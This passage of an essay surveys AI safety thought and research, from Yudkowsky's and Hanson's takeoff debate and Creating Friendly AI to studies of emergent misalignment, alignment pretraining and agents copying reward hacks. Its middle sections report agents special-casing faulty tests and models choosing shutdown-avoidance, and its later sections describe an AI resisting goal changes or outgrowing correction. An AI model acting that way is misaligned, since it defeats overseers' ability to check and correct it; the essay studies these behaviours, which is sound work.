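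He compared the unanimous case to dealing from a deck of cards in which the ace of clubs stands for a hostile superintelligence. Anyone who keeps dealing will eventually turn up the ace, on average about halfway through the deck. If nothing can stop the deal, it makes no difference how good the earlier cards were. The same logic applies to a barrier that faces repeated attempts to breach it.

Yudkowsky extended the card analogy to AIs that their makers deliberately keep below a certain level of ability. If these AIs are too weak to stop anyone from building a stronger one, they don't affect the outcome, and people keep dealing cards until they turn up a superintelligence, "whether it is the ace of hearts or the ace of clubs."

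Suppose AI development is like drawing cards from a deck in which the ace of hearts is a Friendly superintelligence, the other aces are hostile ones, and the first ace drawn ends the game. With one hostile ace and one Friendly ace, the chance of drawing the Friendly one first is one half, however many harmless cards the deck contains. With three hostile aces for each Friendly one, it is one in four. A market full of safe, limited products adds harmless cards, which delays the result but doesn't improve the odds unless people use the delay to learn how to make more Friendly aces.

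Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, drew a similar conclusion about a world in which any AI project could cause a fatal takeoff. Dewey added that a good strategy has to account for many projects that can't or won't pay for safety. In a competitive market, those projects would have lower costs than rivals that do.

Hanson thought a first-mover effect was unlikely. In the debate he listed factors that let one competitor pull far ahead, and argued that information leaks work against such a lead. Earth's current form of life seems to have eliminated all trace of any other, but farming and industry spread to many peoples because others could copy them.

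Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to build better tools with computers, then use those tools to build even better ones. By 1968, Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Hanson argued that if a head start in self-improving tools could let a small group take over the world, this team should have had a chance. Instead, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson explained that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky answered that the outcome depends on how quickly a competitor can use its output to increase its own ability. Engelbart's tools helped his team but did not improve its members' brains.

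The first years of the chatbot industry looked more like Hanson's picture. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and within about a year Google and Anthropic had models of similar ability. But people were still doing nearly all the research then, so this is weak evidence of what will happen when AIs do it.

At that point even a small lead could be decisive. Shulman and Armstrong noted that the second country to test a nuclear bomb did so four years after the first, with much help from espionage. If AI made research a hundred times faster, a three-month lead would equal 25 years of progress at the old rate. They also expected the competitors who were most optimistic or most cavalier about the risks to be more likely to take the lead. The winner gets most of the benefit while everyone shares the danger, so the race favors reckless developers before customers have a choice to make.

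### When the economy no longer needs people

Markets might stop serving people even if no AI seizes power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that institutions have served human interests partly because they needed human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need citizens who work and pay taxes. If AI does nearly all work better and more cheaply, people lose this leverage.

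People's wages fall, and so does their share of total spending. Companies then earn more by serving other companies and their AIs, and they may stop making resource-intensive goods for people. They could even neglect the supply chains that people need to survive. Markets could also become too fast and complicated for anyone to follow, so people would struggle to see what was going wrong or to regulate it.

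Every step on this path could pass Kurzweil's test. For example, a company might replace its staff because AI is cheaper, and its customers would welcome the lower prices. Kurzweil argued that his three technologies were inevitable partly because they would arrive through "hundreds of small steps forward, each benign in itself." But buyers and sellers accept or reject one step at a time, so nobody gets to decide on the whole series.

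One reply is Hanson's argument that people who own capital do not need wages. It works better for manufactured goods than for scarce ones. Hanson conceded that richer neighbors could outbid people for sea views, and he recalled that when cars arrived, most horses could not earn enough to cover their upkeep. Land for growing food is scarce too. If people held a millionth of all wealth and everyone spent the same fraction of their wealth on land, people could afford a millionth of the Earth's land, about 149 square kilometers. Shared among eight billion people, that is slightly more than the area of a postcard each. Those who already own enough land and never have to sell it would be safe, but most people are not in that position.

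Peterson and her coauthors foresaw this difficulty. They argued that civilization serves people only while they have something to exchange, and that once AI makes human skills worthless, people will need capital to exchange instead. They revived Drexler's proposal for an Inheritance Day, when everyone alive would receive an equal, tradable share of the unclaimed resources of space. Trustees would hold most of each share and release it gradually, so beginners could not lose everything at once. The plan takes nothing from present owners, which makes it easier to agree on than redistribution. However, a claim to an asteroid is worth something only if the beings able to reach it respect the claim, so the plan depends on the kind of law Hanson wanted.

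*Position* (2026), which accepts the disempowerment argument, proposes taxing AI by the token, the small unit of text that language models process. It compares the danger to the situation in states that live on oil revenue and so need their citizens less. The comparison is overdrawn, since the paper wrongly says that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Norway is a better guide. It was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it has used the revenue to benefit its citizens. That supports the paper's main practical point that governments should pass such a tax while they still depend on their people.

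The disempowerment argument is also a forecast, and it applies only if AI can do almost everything people are paid to do. Earlier waves of automation moved most workers into new jobs.

People who lose influence as workers might still be able to defend themselves with AIs of their own. An AI adviser could explain the economy to its owner, manage their savings, and warn them of laws that would weaken their position. Such advisers could make up for much of the lost influence. But each adviser would have to stay loyal even when disloyalty was more profitable and its owner could not detect it. Customers could not select for this loyalty because they could not tell which advisers had it.

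## Relying on society to pass its values to machines

Customers would not need to detect disloyalty if AI systems acquired good values from the start, from their builders and the society around them. Kurzweil's remaining fallback relies on this. In 2005 he wrote that the "primary strategy" against hostile strong AI should be to make future AI as likely as possible to reflect "our values of liberty, tolerance, and respect for knowledge and diversity." He thought the best way to do that was to foster those values in society.

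He admitted that this plan was vague ("If this sounds vague, it is") and called it the main means people had of influencing strong AI, though not a foolproof one. He also acknowledged "an apparent lack of consensus" on what human values should be. That is a bigger problem for AI than for antiviral drugs, because people with very different values can still agree on what a vaccine is for.

Kurzweil's list also leaves out who should benefit from these values. Liberty and tolerance would restrain a powerful AI only if the AI extended them to people. The United States declared liberty an unalienable right in 1776 but kept slavery until 1865.

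Kurzweil expected machines to match human intelligence less than 25 years after his book, which left society little time to improve. In 2000 Hall found only modest progress in ethics over the previous forty years, most of it in broadening the view of who deserves consideration. By contrast, Hall estimated that the computing power a dollar could buy had grown about a billionfold in fifty years.

### How values were supposed to pass

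Apart from merger, Kurzweil's writings suggest three ways for machines to acquire values. The most direct is through the choices of the people who build them. He wrote that "the values of its creators" would govern how a partly biological, partly machine intelligence used its powers. But few people build AI, and a tolerant society influences them only as far as they share its outlook. It has even less influence on developers in other countries. Developers also have to know how to give a machine their values.

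Another way to pass on values is to model the machine on the human brain. In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) predicted that within thirty years scientists would have detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions. Engineers would use them to build intelligent machines, so machine intelligence would be "derivative" of biological intelligence. His best example was the work of Lloyd Watts, who had modeled more than a dozen regions that process sound. Watts's software could pick out one speaker against background noise, but that ability had no bearing on whether a machine would be kind.

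Engineers who copied the parts of the brain behind sympathy might get further, but a faithful copy would also include rivalry and rage. Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, argued that people have to accept the competitive motives they evolved with but can design the motives of their machines. On this view, copying the brain would give up the main advantage of building a mind from scratch.

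A copy of the brain's basic design would not contain an adult's values. Kurzweil estimated that the human genome holds about 23 million bytes of useful information, and that describing the brain's connections would take a million times as much. The rest develops as the brain organizes itself in response to a person's experience. A machine built on the same design would need something like an upbringing, so this route to human values also depends on life among people. Kurzweil expected strong AI to reflect human values because it would develop within human society and its infrastructure.

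### Moravec's children and Hall's conscience

Moravec, the roboticist whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, described the same inheritance in *Robot* (1999). He wrote that intelligent machines would "learn our skills, and share our goals and values," and that people could see them as the children of their minds. He did not expect people to stay in charge. His 1988 book *Mind Children* had pictured humanity "usurped by its own artificial progeny." When Charles Platt raised this worry in a 1995 interview for *Wired*, Moravec replied that the robots would no more mean humanity's extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults.

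Comparing machines to children assumes that machines would care about us, which is what the comparison needs to show. Children usually care about their parents, but they are born with human brains and depend on their parents for years. Moravec told Platt that household robots would have their owners' interests at heart "because that's how it's programmed." In that case the programmers supply the affection, and the comparison to children gives no reason to expect it.

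Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, explained in more detail how people would shape the machines. He expected robots of the 2010s to have "conditioning modules" that made an action more or less likely depending on how it turned out. Owners could train them like circus animals, by saying "good!" or "bad!" Developers now do something similar when they adjust language models using people's ratings of their answers. Moravec thought that by about 2050 robots would run whole companies, and people would build the law into each company's character. These companies would have no desire to cheat, but they might find "creative interpretations" of their laws. People would therefore have to adjust the laws for a while.

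Moravec did not expect this arrangement to last everywhere. Some companies would move into space, beyond the reach of human voters and customers. They would redesign themselves, their built-in laws would matter less over time, and which principles survived would depend on natural selection. Moravec hoped that decency would survive because trustworthy beings find more partners. But he also wrote that in space an entity that fell behind its neighbors would probably be eaten, and that the same might routinely happen to humans who stayed too long on Earth. In his account, machines reliably keep human values only while people have the power to enforce them.

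Hall's 2000 essay explains why living among people might not be enough to give a machine their values, even at the start. He agreed that most people learn morality "by osmosis," much as they learn the grammar of their first language, but only because their brains are built for it. A cat raised in the same house as a child hears the same sentences and never learns to talk. Hall thought people also have an inborn moral sense, which lets them absorb their society's code and then obey it against their own interests. A machine without this sense could learn the same rules but treat them only as facts about how people behave.

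Hall used corporations as an example. They consist of people, operate in human society and have to obey its laws. Yet Hall thought they lacked the "ethical organs" that would make them learn and follow ordinary standards of decency even against their own interests, and he noted that they often influence the laws that bind them. If corporations have not absorbed society's values, it is unclear why a machine would.

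Hall expected machines to evolve consciences eventually, but only after many societies of AIs had ruined themselves by fighting. He wanted people to build consciences into machines, because powerful machines without them would be "superhuman sociopaths." He thought machines with a conscience could become morally better than people, and that people had a duty to create them. Unlike Kurzweil, who hoped AI would preserve its makers' values, Hall hoped it would improve on them.

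Improvement is a risky goal without a clear standard for what counts as better. Hall judged moral codes largely by whether they made a society thrive. Peter Voss, a fellow member of the Foresight circle, complained in *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'* that Hall had neither clearly defined nor justified this standard, which Voss called "group dynamism." The standard could also work against humans, since a society of machines might thrive better without sharing the Earth. Hall thought moral codes were under natural pressure to include outsiders, but only where competition for resources was not too strong.

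Kurzweil's strategy of relying on society to pass its values to machines faces two objections. First, a machine can know what people value without acting on it, as a good con artist does. Second, a society that passes on its tolerance will pass on its cruelty and dishonesty by the same means.

### What language models have inherited

Researchers can test these objections with language models. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict huge amounts of text, most of it written by people. They then train it to behave as a helpful assistant, in a stage called post-training. Pretraining is the closest thing so far to a society passing its values to a machine, because nobody writes a list of values for the model at this stage.

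In their ordinary work, models express values that most people would welcome. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied a week of conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. They kept the 308,210 conversations that called for judgment and used a Claude model to label the values in each answer, identifying 3,307 in all. The most common were helpfulness and professionalism, each in 23 percent of the conversations, and transparency, in 17 percent. Claude often echoed a user's good values, such as authenticity, and it countered deception with honesty.

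This is encouraging for Kurzweil, but the most common values are those of a good employee. They closely match Anthropic's stated aim of making Claude helpful, honest and harmless, so they may come more from the company's post-training than from society at large. The researchers recorded what Claude expressed in conversation, which is weak evidence of what a model would do if it had power over people.

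Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested whether the values a model states match the advice it then gives. They wrote 4,941 scenarios in which someone asks for advice, and asked each model which of ten basic values, such as security and benevolence, the advice should encourage. Then they had the model give the advice and scored how well it matched the stated values, with 1 as a perfect match. Four models scored between 0.44 and 0.48, while random labels scored about 0.30. Three of the models scored lower when they reasoned step by step before answering.

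Part of this gap may be harmless, because the scoring counts a value as neutral if the advice never touches on it. A model that favors benevolence and then gives plain practical advice therefore loses points. But *STONIC* (2026) found a similar inconsistency by another method. The values a model endorsed one at a time predicted its choice between conflicting values in only ten of the 35 model configurations.

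The inconsistency seems to begin in pretraining. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) examined a model before it was trained as an assistant. Its priorities already shifted when the researchers changed the perspective it was asked to take or put it under pressure, and later training only adjusted these shifts. This makes sense if a model learns from everyone who writes, because it would acquire the values of both good and bad people and express different ones depending partly on the situation.

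### Changing what a model reads about AI

The most direct test of Kurzweil's strategy would be to change what a society writes and see whether its machines behave differently. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this on a small scale in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four language models that differed mainly in the text about AI they were trained on. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out, including stories about evil machines. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other.

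The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. The bad choice was always tempting, because it would help an AI gain resources, for example, or avoid a shutdown. The invented documents covered situations like those in one set of questions but not those in the other. The models made the bad choice this often:

| What the model read | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
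|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Kurzweil was right that the surrounding culture affects how a machine behaves. The good examples also improved the model's choices in situations they did not describe, and the effect persisted after post-training. After all four models had received the same assistant training and were instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with good examples made the bad choice 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text.

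But the ordinary text, which is what society actually passed on, made the model worse than one trained on little text about AI. People have written a great deal about machines that deceive and rebel, including warnings like Joy's. The remedy was millions of documents that the researchers had other AI models write to order, so it came from a choice by the machine's creators and not from a more tolerant society.

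The results are also limited because the models were small and answering a multiple-choice question is much easier than resisting a real temptation. Bad examples didn't always do lasting harm, either. After post-training, the model trained on extra stories about bad AI did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away.

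### When narrow training changes everything

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a small amount of bad training in one area can change a model's behavior in many others. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. Afterward it gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they prepared 6,000 questions and trained separate copies of the model on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. They tested the copies with 44 unrelated prompts, such as asking what the model would do as ruler of the world. Only the copies trained on wrong answers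 became broadly misaligned. One copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

Later experiments show how large the effect can be. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four smaller models on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. Afterward, 17 to 35 percent of the models' answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with less than half a percent after training on good answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27 to 35 percent after narrow training in medicine, finance or sports. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a model gave acceptable answers more than 95 percent of the time before similar training and misaligned answers more than 40 percent of the time after it. The model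 did worst on questions about safety and harm, which were closest to the bad advice.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o and found a pattern of activity they named the "toxic persona," because in ordinary text it responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model less so. They concluded that a model probably learns many characters during pretraining, including bad ones. Training it on bad advice brings out a character who would give such advice, along with the rest of that character's behavior.

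This strongly supports the objection that society passes on its vices. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the ones that most activated such patterns, and found stories of villains, domination and abuse. They could not see the models' actual training text, so the search shows only what kind of writing may be responsible. Further training on the documents themselves mostly made the models incoherent rather than misaligned. After training on questions and answers that another AI had written from the same material, the models gave misaligned answers up to about a tenth of the time.

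The good characters are also still there, which helps Kurzweil's case. Wang and colleagues took the model they had corrupted with 6,000 examples of insecure code and removed nearly all the misalignment by training it on about 120 examples of secure code. A similar amount of correct health advice worked almost as well, so good behavior also spread from one subject to others.

A conscience of the kind Hall wanted would not change so easily in either direction. He thought a moral code had to withstand self-interest and common sense for generations, but these models lost their good behavior after training on a few thousand wrong answers. Even a mix of 25 percent subtly incorrect health advice and 75 percent correct material caused some misalignment, and a company could train on such a mix by accident.

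### Cheating among AI agents

Kurzweil expected AI to keep its values by living in society, so training is only part of its upbringing. AI agents increasingly work in teams, so much of the society they encounter consists of other AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how they influence one another in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent was a separate session of one of six commercial models, and most used a single OpenAI model.

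Every agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Each was told not to tailor its program to the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. A cheating agent wrote code that recognized the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly helped. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

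Vaid also placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. When the agents moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated. But in another experiment, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had not.

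Agents do pick up norms, including good ones, from those around them, as Kurzweil hoped. When a team had one cheater and nobody posted a warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. Only 12 did after one honest teammate had posted a warning, and 2 after two had. However, what the group accepted influenced agents more than the written rule did. Once the record marked a cheat as accepted, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning. This evidence suggests that a society that professes honesty but rewards cheating would teach its machines to cheat.

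The agents may have been copying a method more than a moral standard, since the cheat they saw was the only code that passed. That would explain why so many copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected. But the label made a large difference even when the code was identical, so approval mattered too. Vaid used only programming problems and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating spreads this way in ordinary work.

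One model, Claude Opus 5.5, resisted completely, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in how companies train their models may partly explain this. If so, the creators' choices would again matter more than the surrounding society. But Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

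## Friendly AI: designing the machine's goals

If a machine's behavior depends mainly on its creators' choices, somebody has to work out which choices would make it safe. Yudkowsky attempted this in *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length design for a machine's goals. It appeared in June 2001, four years before Kurzweil wrote that no purely technical strategy would work. Yudkowsky's employer, the small nonprofit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, published the design and hoped to build the AI itself. Drexler, who had proposed active shields against nanotechnology, wrote in an endorsement that the institute had begun to fill "one of the greatest remaining blank spots in the picture of humanity's future."

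Yudkowsky wanted the design to hold up under the worst conditions he could think of. He compared this to planning a toll bridge, where a cautious accountant assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Taking the engineer's approach, he assumed that an AI might reach superintelligence within weeks or hours, would have advanced nanotechnology, and could hide its thoughts if it tried. He also assumed that its programmers would make basic philosophical mistakes, so most of the design is about how an AI could recover from their mistakes.

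### Why he gave up on containment

Barriers are useless under these assumptions. Yudkowsky wrote, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." He used the term "adversarial attitude" for the habit of treating an AI as an enemy to restrain, and thought it came from instincts people evolved for dealing with one another. Humans resent low status and sometimes rebel because their ancestors competed for food and mates. An AI has no such ancestors, so he saw no reason to expect resentment in one unless somebody put it there.

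He thought stories about genies who twist their masters' wishes had misled people in the same way. Orders from someone else can be misread, but a person who decides to cross the street doesn't worry about misreading that decision and paving the street over. He wanted programmers to create what he called "unity of will" by giving the AI whatever in their own minds produces their wishes, so that the AI would form the same wishes itself.

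Yudkowsky still wanted safeguards, but only ones the AI would agree to. A Friendly AI asked to assess a new, untested AI would presumably recommend precautions, and if it had no bias in its own favor, it would recommend the same ones for itself. One example was a recorder that writes a readable account of the AI's thoughts to storage the AI cannot alter. If the AI began to go wrong and planned to hide something, the plan would be on record before the AI could carry it out. This works only if a person reading the record can recognize the plan, and Yudkowsky claimed just that the recorder was better than nothing.

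### Goals as estimates

An AI can resist its programmers without feeling human resentment. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI is built with three goals, and its programmers want to delete the third. The AI predicts that its future self would then pursue only the other two, which is worse by the standard of its present goals, so it blocks the change.

His remedy is called "external reference semantics." The AI treats the description of its goal as a hypothesis about something outside itself, much as a belief about the color of the sky is a hypothesis about the real sky. The programmers know more about Friendliness than a young AI does, so it treats what they say as evidence.

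Suppose the AI is 90 percent confident that some action is Friendly. It believes the programmers would condemn an unfriendly action nine times in ten, but would condemn a Friendly one only once in 10,000 times. A programmer then tells it that the action is unfriendly. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence:

P(unfriendly, given the warning) = (0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.0001) ≈ 99.9%

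A programmer can reverse the AI's opinion with one sentence. The AI also has a reason to keep the programmers able to correct it, because it expects to make better choices with their help.

The result depends heavily on how much the AI trusts its programmers. If it thought they wrongly condemned one Friendly action in ten, the same warning would leave it only 50 percent sure that the action was unfriendly. It also learns how much to trust them largely from the programmers themselves. Yudkowsky accepted this circularity because the AI can check many of their statements, but he concluded that programmers must never exaggerate. If they claim 99 percent confidence in a hundred statements and only 95 prove true, the AI will discount whatever they say next. A deliberate lie would be far worse, because the AI would have to doubt everything they had taught it, including its methods for detecting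 lies.

The AI's reason to listen to its programmers is also temporary. If *q* is its chance of choosing correctly alone and *r* is its chance after asking them, asking improves its chance by *r* − *q*. In Yudkowsky's illustration, the AI chooses correctly half the time alone and 90 percent of the time after asking, a gain of 40 percentage points. As the AI learns, *q* rises toward *r* and the gain disappears.

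He expected this to happen. Past what he called the Bayesian Boundary, a superintelligence could predict anything its programmers might say, so hearing them say it would add nothing. It would then follow the instructions it predicted they would give for good reasons. That is harmless if the AI has understood them correctly, but an AI that had misunderstood them and was confident it had not would also stop listening.

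### Tracing values to their sources

Yudkowsky illustrated the next problem with a story about a programmer who tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. The AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. If its goals are fixed, it ignores his protests. In a second version, its goal is to keep him satisfied with its goals, so it offers to rewire his brain until he is. To do better, the AI has to work out the reasons for the programmer's words and feelings.

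This is the purpose of "shaper/anchor semantics." A shaper is anything that influences a person's moral beliefs, such as the principle that everyone counts equally, or the deeper tendency to want a reason before treating anyone differently. Suppose someone proposes that an AI should give half weight to requests from people whose surnames end in *p*. Most people would reject this because they see no reason for it. The proposer might then claim that such people give 90 percent of all mime performances and deserve the lower weight. The claim is false, but by making it she accepts that she needs a reason. An AI that learned the reasons behind the rejection, and not only the verdict, could judge cases that nobody had discussed with it.

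Knowing the reasons behind its programmers' judgments would also let the AI correct their mistakes. If a judgment combines a sound principle with a factual error, the AI can keep the principle, correct the error and reach the judgment the programmer should have reached. Programmers often cannot explain all their reasons, so they can mark a judgment as an anchor, which tells the AI to look for whatever reasons they had in mind. If their stated argument for a prohibition fails, the AI keeps the prohibition and looks for a better argument that they may have had but could not put into words.

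Yudkowsky hoped to base the AI's values on the parts of the mind that all people share, so that the programmers' personal opinions would not decide the outcome. If someone could superimpose all human minds, he argued, selfish desires would mostly cancel out because each person favors someone different, while altruistic desires would reinforce one another like the light waves in a laser. He required at least as much agreement as people already have, and guessed that 95 percent of people would object to an AI that exterminated humanity to solve the Riemann hypothesis.

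This answers the lack of consensus on values more directly than Kurzweil did. But people share faults as well as virtues, and shared faults would not cancel out. For example, most people care much less about the suffering of farm animals than about that of their own pets, and an AI built from what humans have in common might amplify that indifference along with their kindness to one another.

### Correcting the design itself

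The programmers might also make a mistake in the design of the goal system, which correcting individual goals would not fix. Yudkowsky's proposal for handling this, "causal validity semantics," starts from the example of a typing error. An AI means to type "friendly," but something makes the third letter a *q*. Unless the AI finds a reason to prefer "frqendly," it deletes the *q* because the letter did not come from its plan.

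He wanted the AI to look at its own code and goals in the same way. It would check whether each part was there because of what its makers were trying to do. A programming bug, radiation damage and a misguided theory of Friendliness would all count as stray letters. If the programmers came to regret the entire design, the AI should understand why and rewrite itself.

In the story about the programmer, an AI with this ability accepts his correction, but it has already transformed the Midwest while they were talking. Only a fourth version asks before acting, because it has gotten goals wrong before and reasons that a ten-second delay does much less harm than destroying the Midwest by mistake. Yudkowsky planned to teach this sort of caution through "wisdom tournaments," in which an AI would have to make the right decision despite false information, deliberate bugs or having half its mind switched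 off.

Yudkowsky did not fully solve a problem that arises when an AI traces its values to their causes. He relied on the rule that an effect cannot be more valid than its cause. Under that rule, the AI's values are only as good as its programmers' values, which came from evolution, which in turn came from chemistry that valued nothing. An AI that followed the rule all the way back would conclude that nothing mattered. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should instead judge its values against one another as a whole, as a human philosopher does, but admitted that he was "still slightly shaky on this part." An AI with bad values might also approve of them when it judged them this way. He thought his AI would notice and reject anything arbitrary, but its standards for doing so would have to come from the programmers. He had no argument that would persuade a mind that cared about nothing, so the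 programmers would also have to supply the AI's first concern for Friendliness and get it roughly right.

### Controlled ascent

An AI that improved itself quickly could outrun its moral education. Yudkowsky's precaution was a "controlled ascent," in which the AI counts its own improvements and slows down when too many have gone by without a person checking them. In his example, an ordinary day brings about 1,000 improvements. The programmers press a button to confirm that they have looked at the AI and that it still seems fine. He suggested thresholds like these:

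| Unchecked improvements | Response |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | The system sends the programmers an early alert |
| 50,000 | The AI stops working on its own long-term growth and calls the programmers |
| 51,000 | The AI goes into stasis until they arrive |
| 51,050 | In a less mature AI, a separate piece of code saves everything and shuts the system down |

The AI is supposed to cooperate because it values growth only as a means. A more capable Friendly AI can do more good, but one that grows too far without guidance may stop being Friendly. In Yudkowsky's illustrative figures, further growth is worth +1,000 to the AI at first. After 50,000 unchecked improvements, it is worth −100, so the AI would rather wait. After 51,000, it is worth −10,000. The gap of 1,000 improvements allows for learning that happens automatically after the AI has stopped trying to improve.

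At the ordinary rate, the programmers could take a two-week vacation and return to only 14,000 unchecked improvements. If the rate rose to 10,000 an hour, they would have to check the AI's work every five hours to keep it running at full speed.

This was the most practical idea in *Creating Friendly AI*. It requires no theory of morality, and Yudkowsky recommended that every self-improving program have at least a simple version, a counter connected to an automatic shutdown. He pointed out that Eurisko, an earlier program of this kind by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, had no safeguard except that it was incapable of runaway self-improvement.

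A counter cannot distinguish important improvements from trivial ones, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, so an AI might make a decisive breakthrough long before the alarm. The pause also helps only if the programmers can judge what has changed. One person spending a minute on each of 50,000 improvements would need more than three months of eight-hour days. Yudkowsky doubted that a Friendly AI could accept a permanent pause, and he wanted a short one because a less careful project might catch up, so the programmers would have the least time to check the AI when it was changing fastest.

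### His case against bans and regulation

In the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky rejected relinquishment as impossible. Joy had written that "we" should give up dangerous technologies, and Yudkowsky answered that humanity is not united enough to be a "we." He argued that if humanity could agree not to develop AI, it could end world hunger much more easily. He suggested that anyone who hoped to turn the whole world away from computing first try something simpler, such as getting every country to give up nuclear weapons. Even if most governments banned AI, he expected that as computers got faster, countries that ignored the ban would be able to build it, then a lone hacker would, and eventually it could arise by accident.

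He distinguished between preventing an invention and preventing its widespread use. A ban on human cloning can succeed even if a few laboratories break it, because cloning stays rare, but a single violation is enough to defeat a ban on superintelligence if the first such AI decides the outcome for everyone.

His nuclear test is stricter than it needs to be. Countries have not given up nuclear weapons, but treaties and pressure have helped keep the number of nuclear-armed countries to nine. A ban on AI that lasted only a few decades could be valuable if researchers used the time well. The lone hacker has not appeared, because developers train the most capable systems in enormous data centers full of specialized chips, and governments can find those data centers. But the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling, so this may only postpone the problem he described.

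Yudkowsky also opposed regulation, partly because he expected legislators to choose whatever sounded safest. That would probably mean unbreakable commands like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. Regulators would see an AI's ability to question and revise its own goals as a loophole and close it, but his whole design relied on that ability.

His other argument was that inspectors could not verify some of what Friendly AI requires. One of the Foresight Institute's nanotechnology guidelines advises engineers to encrypt a replicator's blueprint so that any copying error scrambles it, and an inspector can check whether they have. Checking an AI's code for features such as external reference semantics would be harder but possible. But nobody could verify in court that the programmers had been honest with the AI or had achieved unity of will with it. Yudkowsky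 compared a law requiring these to one requiring modular code, meaning code built from cleanly separated parts. Programmers who did not understand the idea would write code that only looked modular.

He was right that a goal is harder to inspect than a blueprint, but laws can still cover things inspectors can check. For example, a regulator could easily require every self-improving system to have the improvements counter he had described.

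Yudkowsky preferred to rely on the best researchers having the most advanced projects. He argued that a review board would help only if at least one leading project understood Friendliness less well than the board did. But he also said that faster computers would let less skilled people take the lead, and that once brute force was enough to create AI, a careless project would beat a careful one. He thought humanity might survive such a race among ten leading projects, but not among a hundred.

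Yudkowsky recommended "selective support" over bans and rules. This meant speeding up the technology one wants to arrive first. Every additional supporter helps a project a little, while a ban is useless until it has enough political power behind it. This is the defense-first position applied to AI itself, with the safe version as the defense. The position is more plausible if safety takes little extra work, and Yudkowsky predicted that programmers would spend less than a tenth as much time on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. Competition would then discourage safety much less than Vinge had feared. However, Yudkowsky was estimating the work required for something nobody had tried to build.

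The institute later became less absolute. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) said the kind of restrictive treaty Joy had in mind would be difficult to enforce, but did not call it impossible. It also recommended research into international cooperation that might prevent an arms race. Yudkowsky has since called for a halt.

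### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gave a new account of what a Friendly AI should aim for. It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, mistakenly believing that the diamond is there when it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but would not help him. Yudkowsky used "volition" for what Fred really wants, as distinct from what he asks for.

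Working out a person's volition can require more than correcting a factual mistake. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says he has to stop Steve from hurting people. An AI able to read Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and has invented the justification. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky concluded that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

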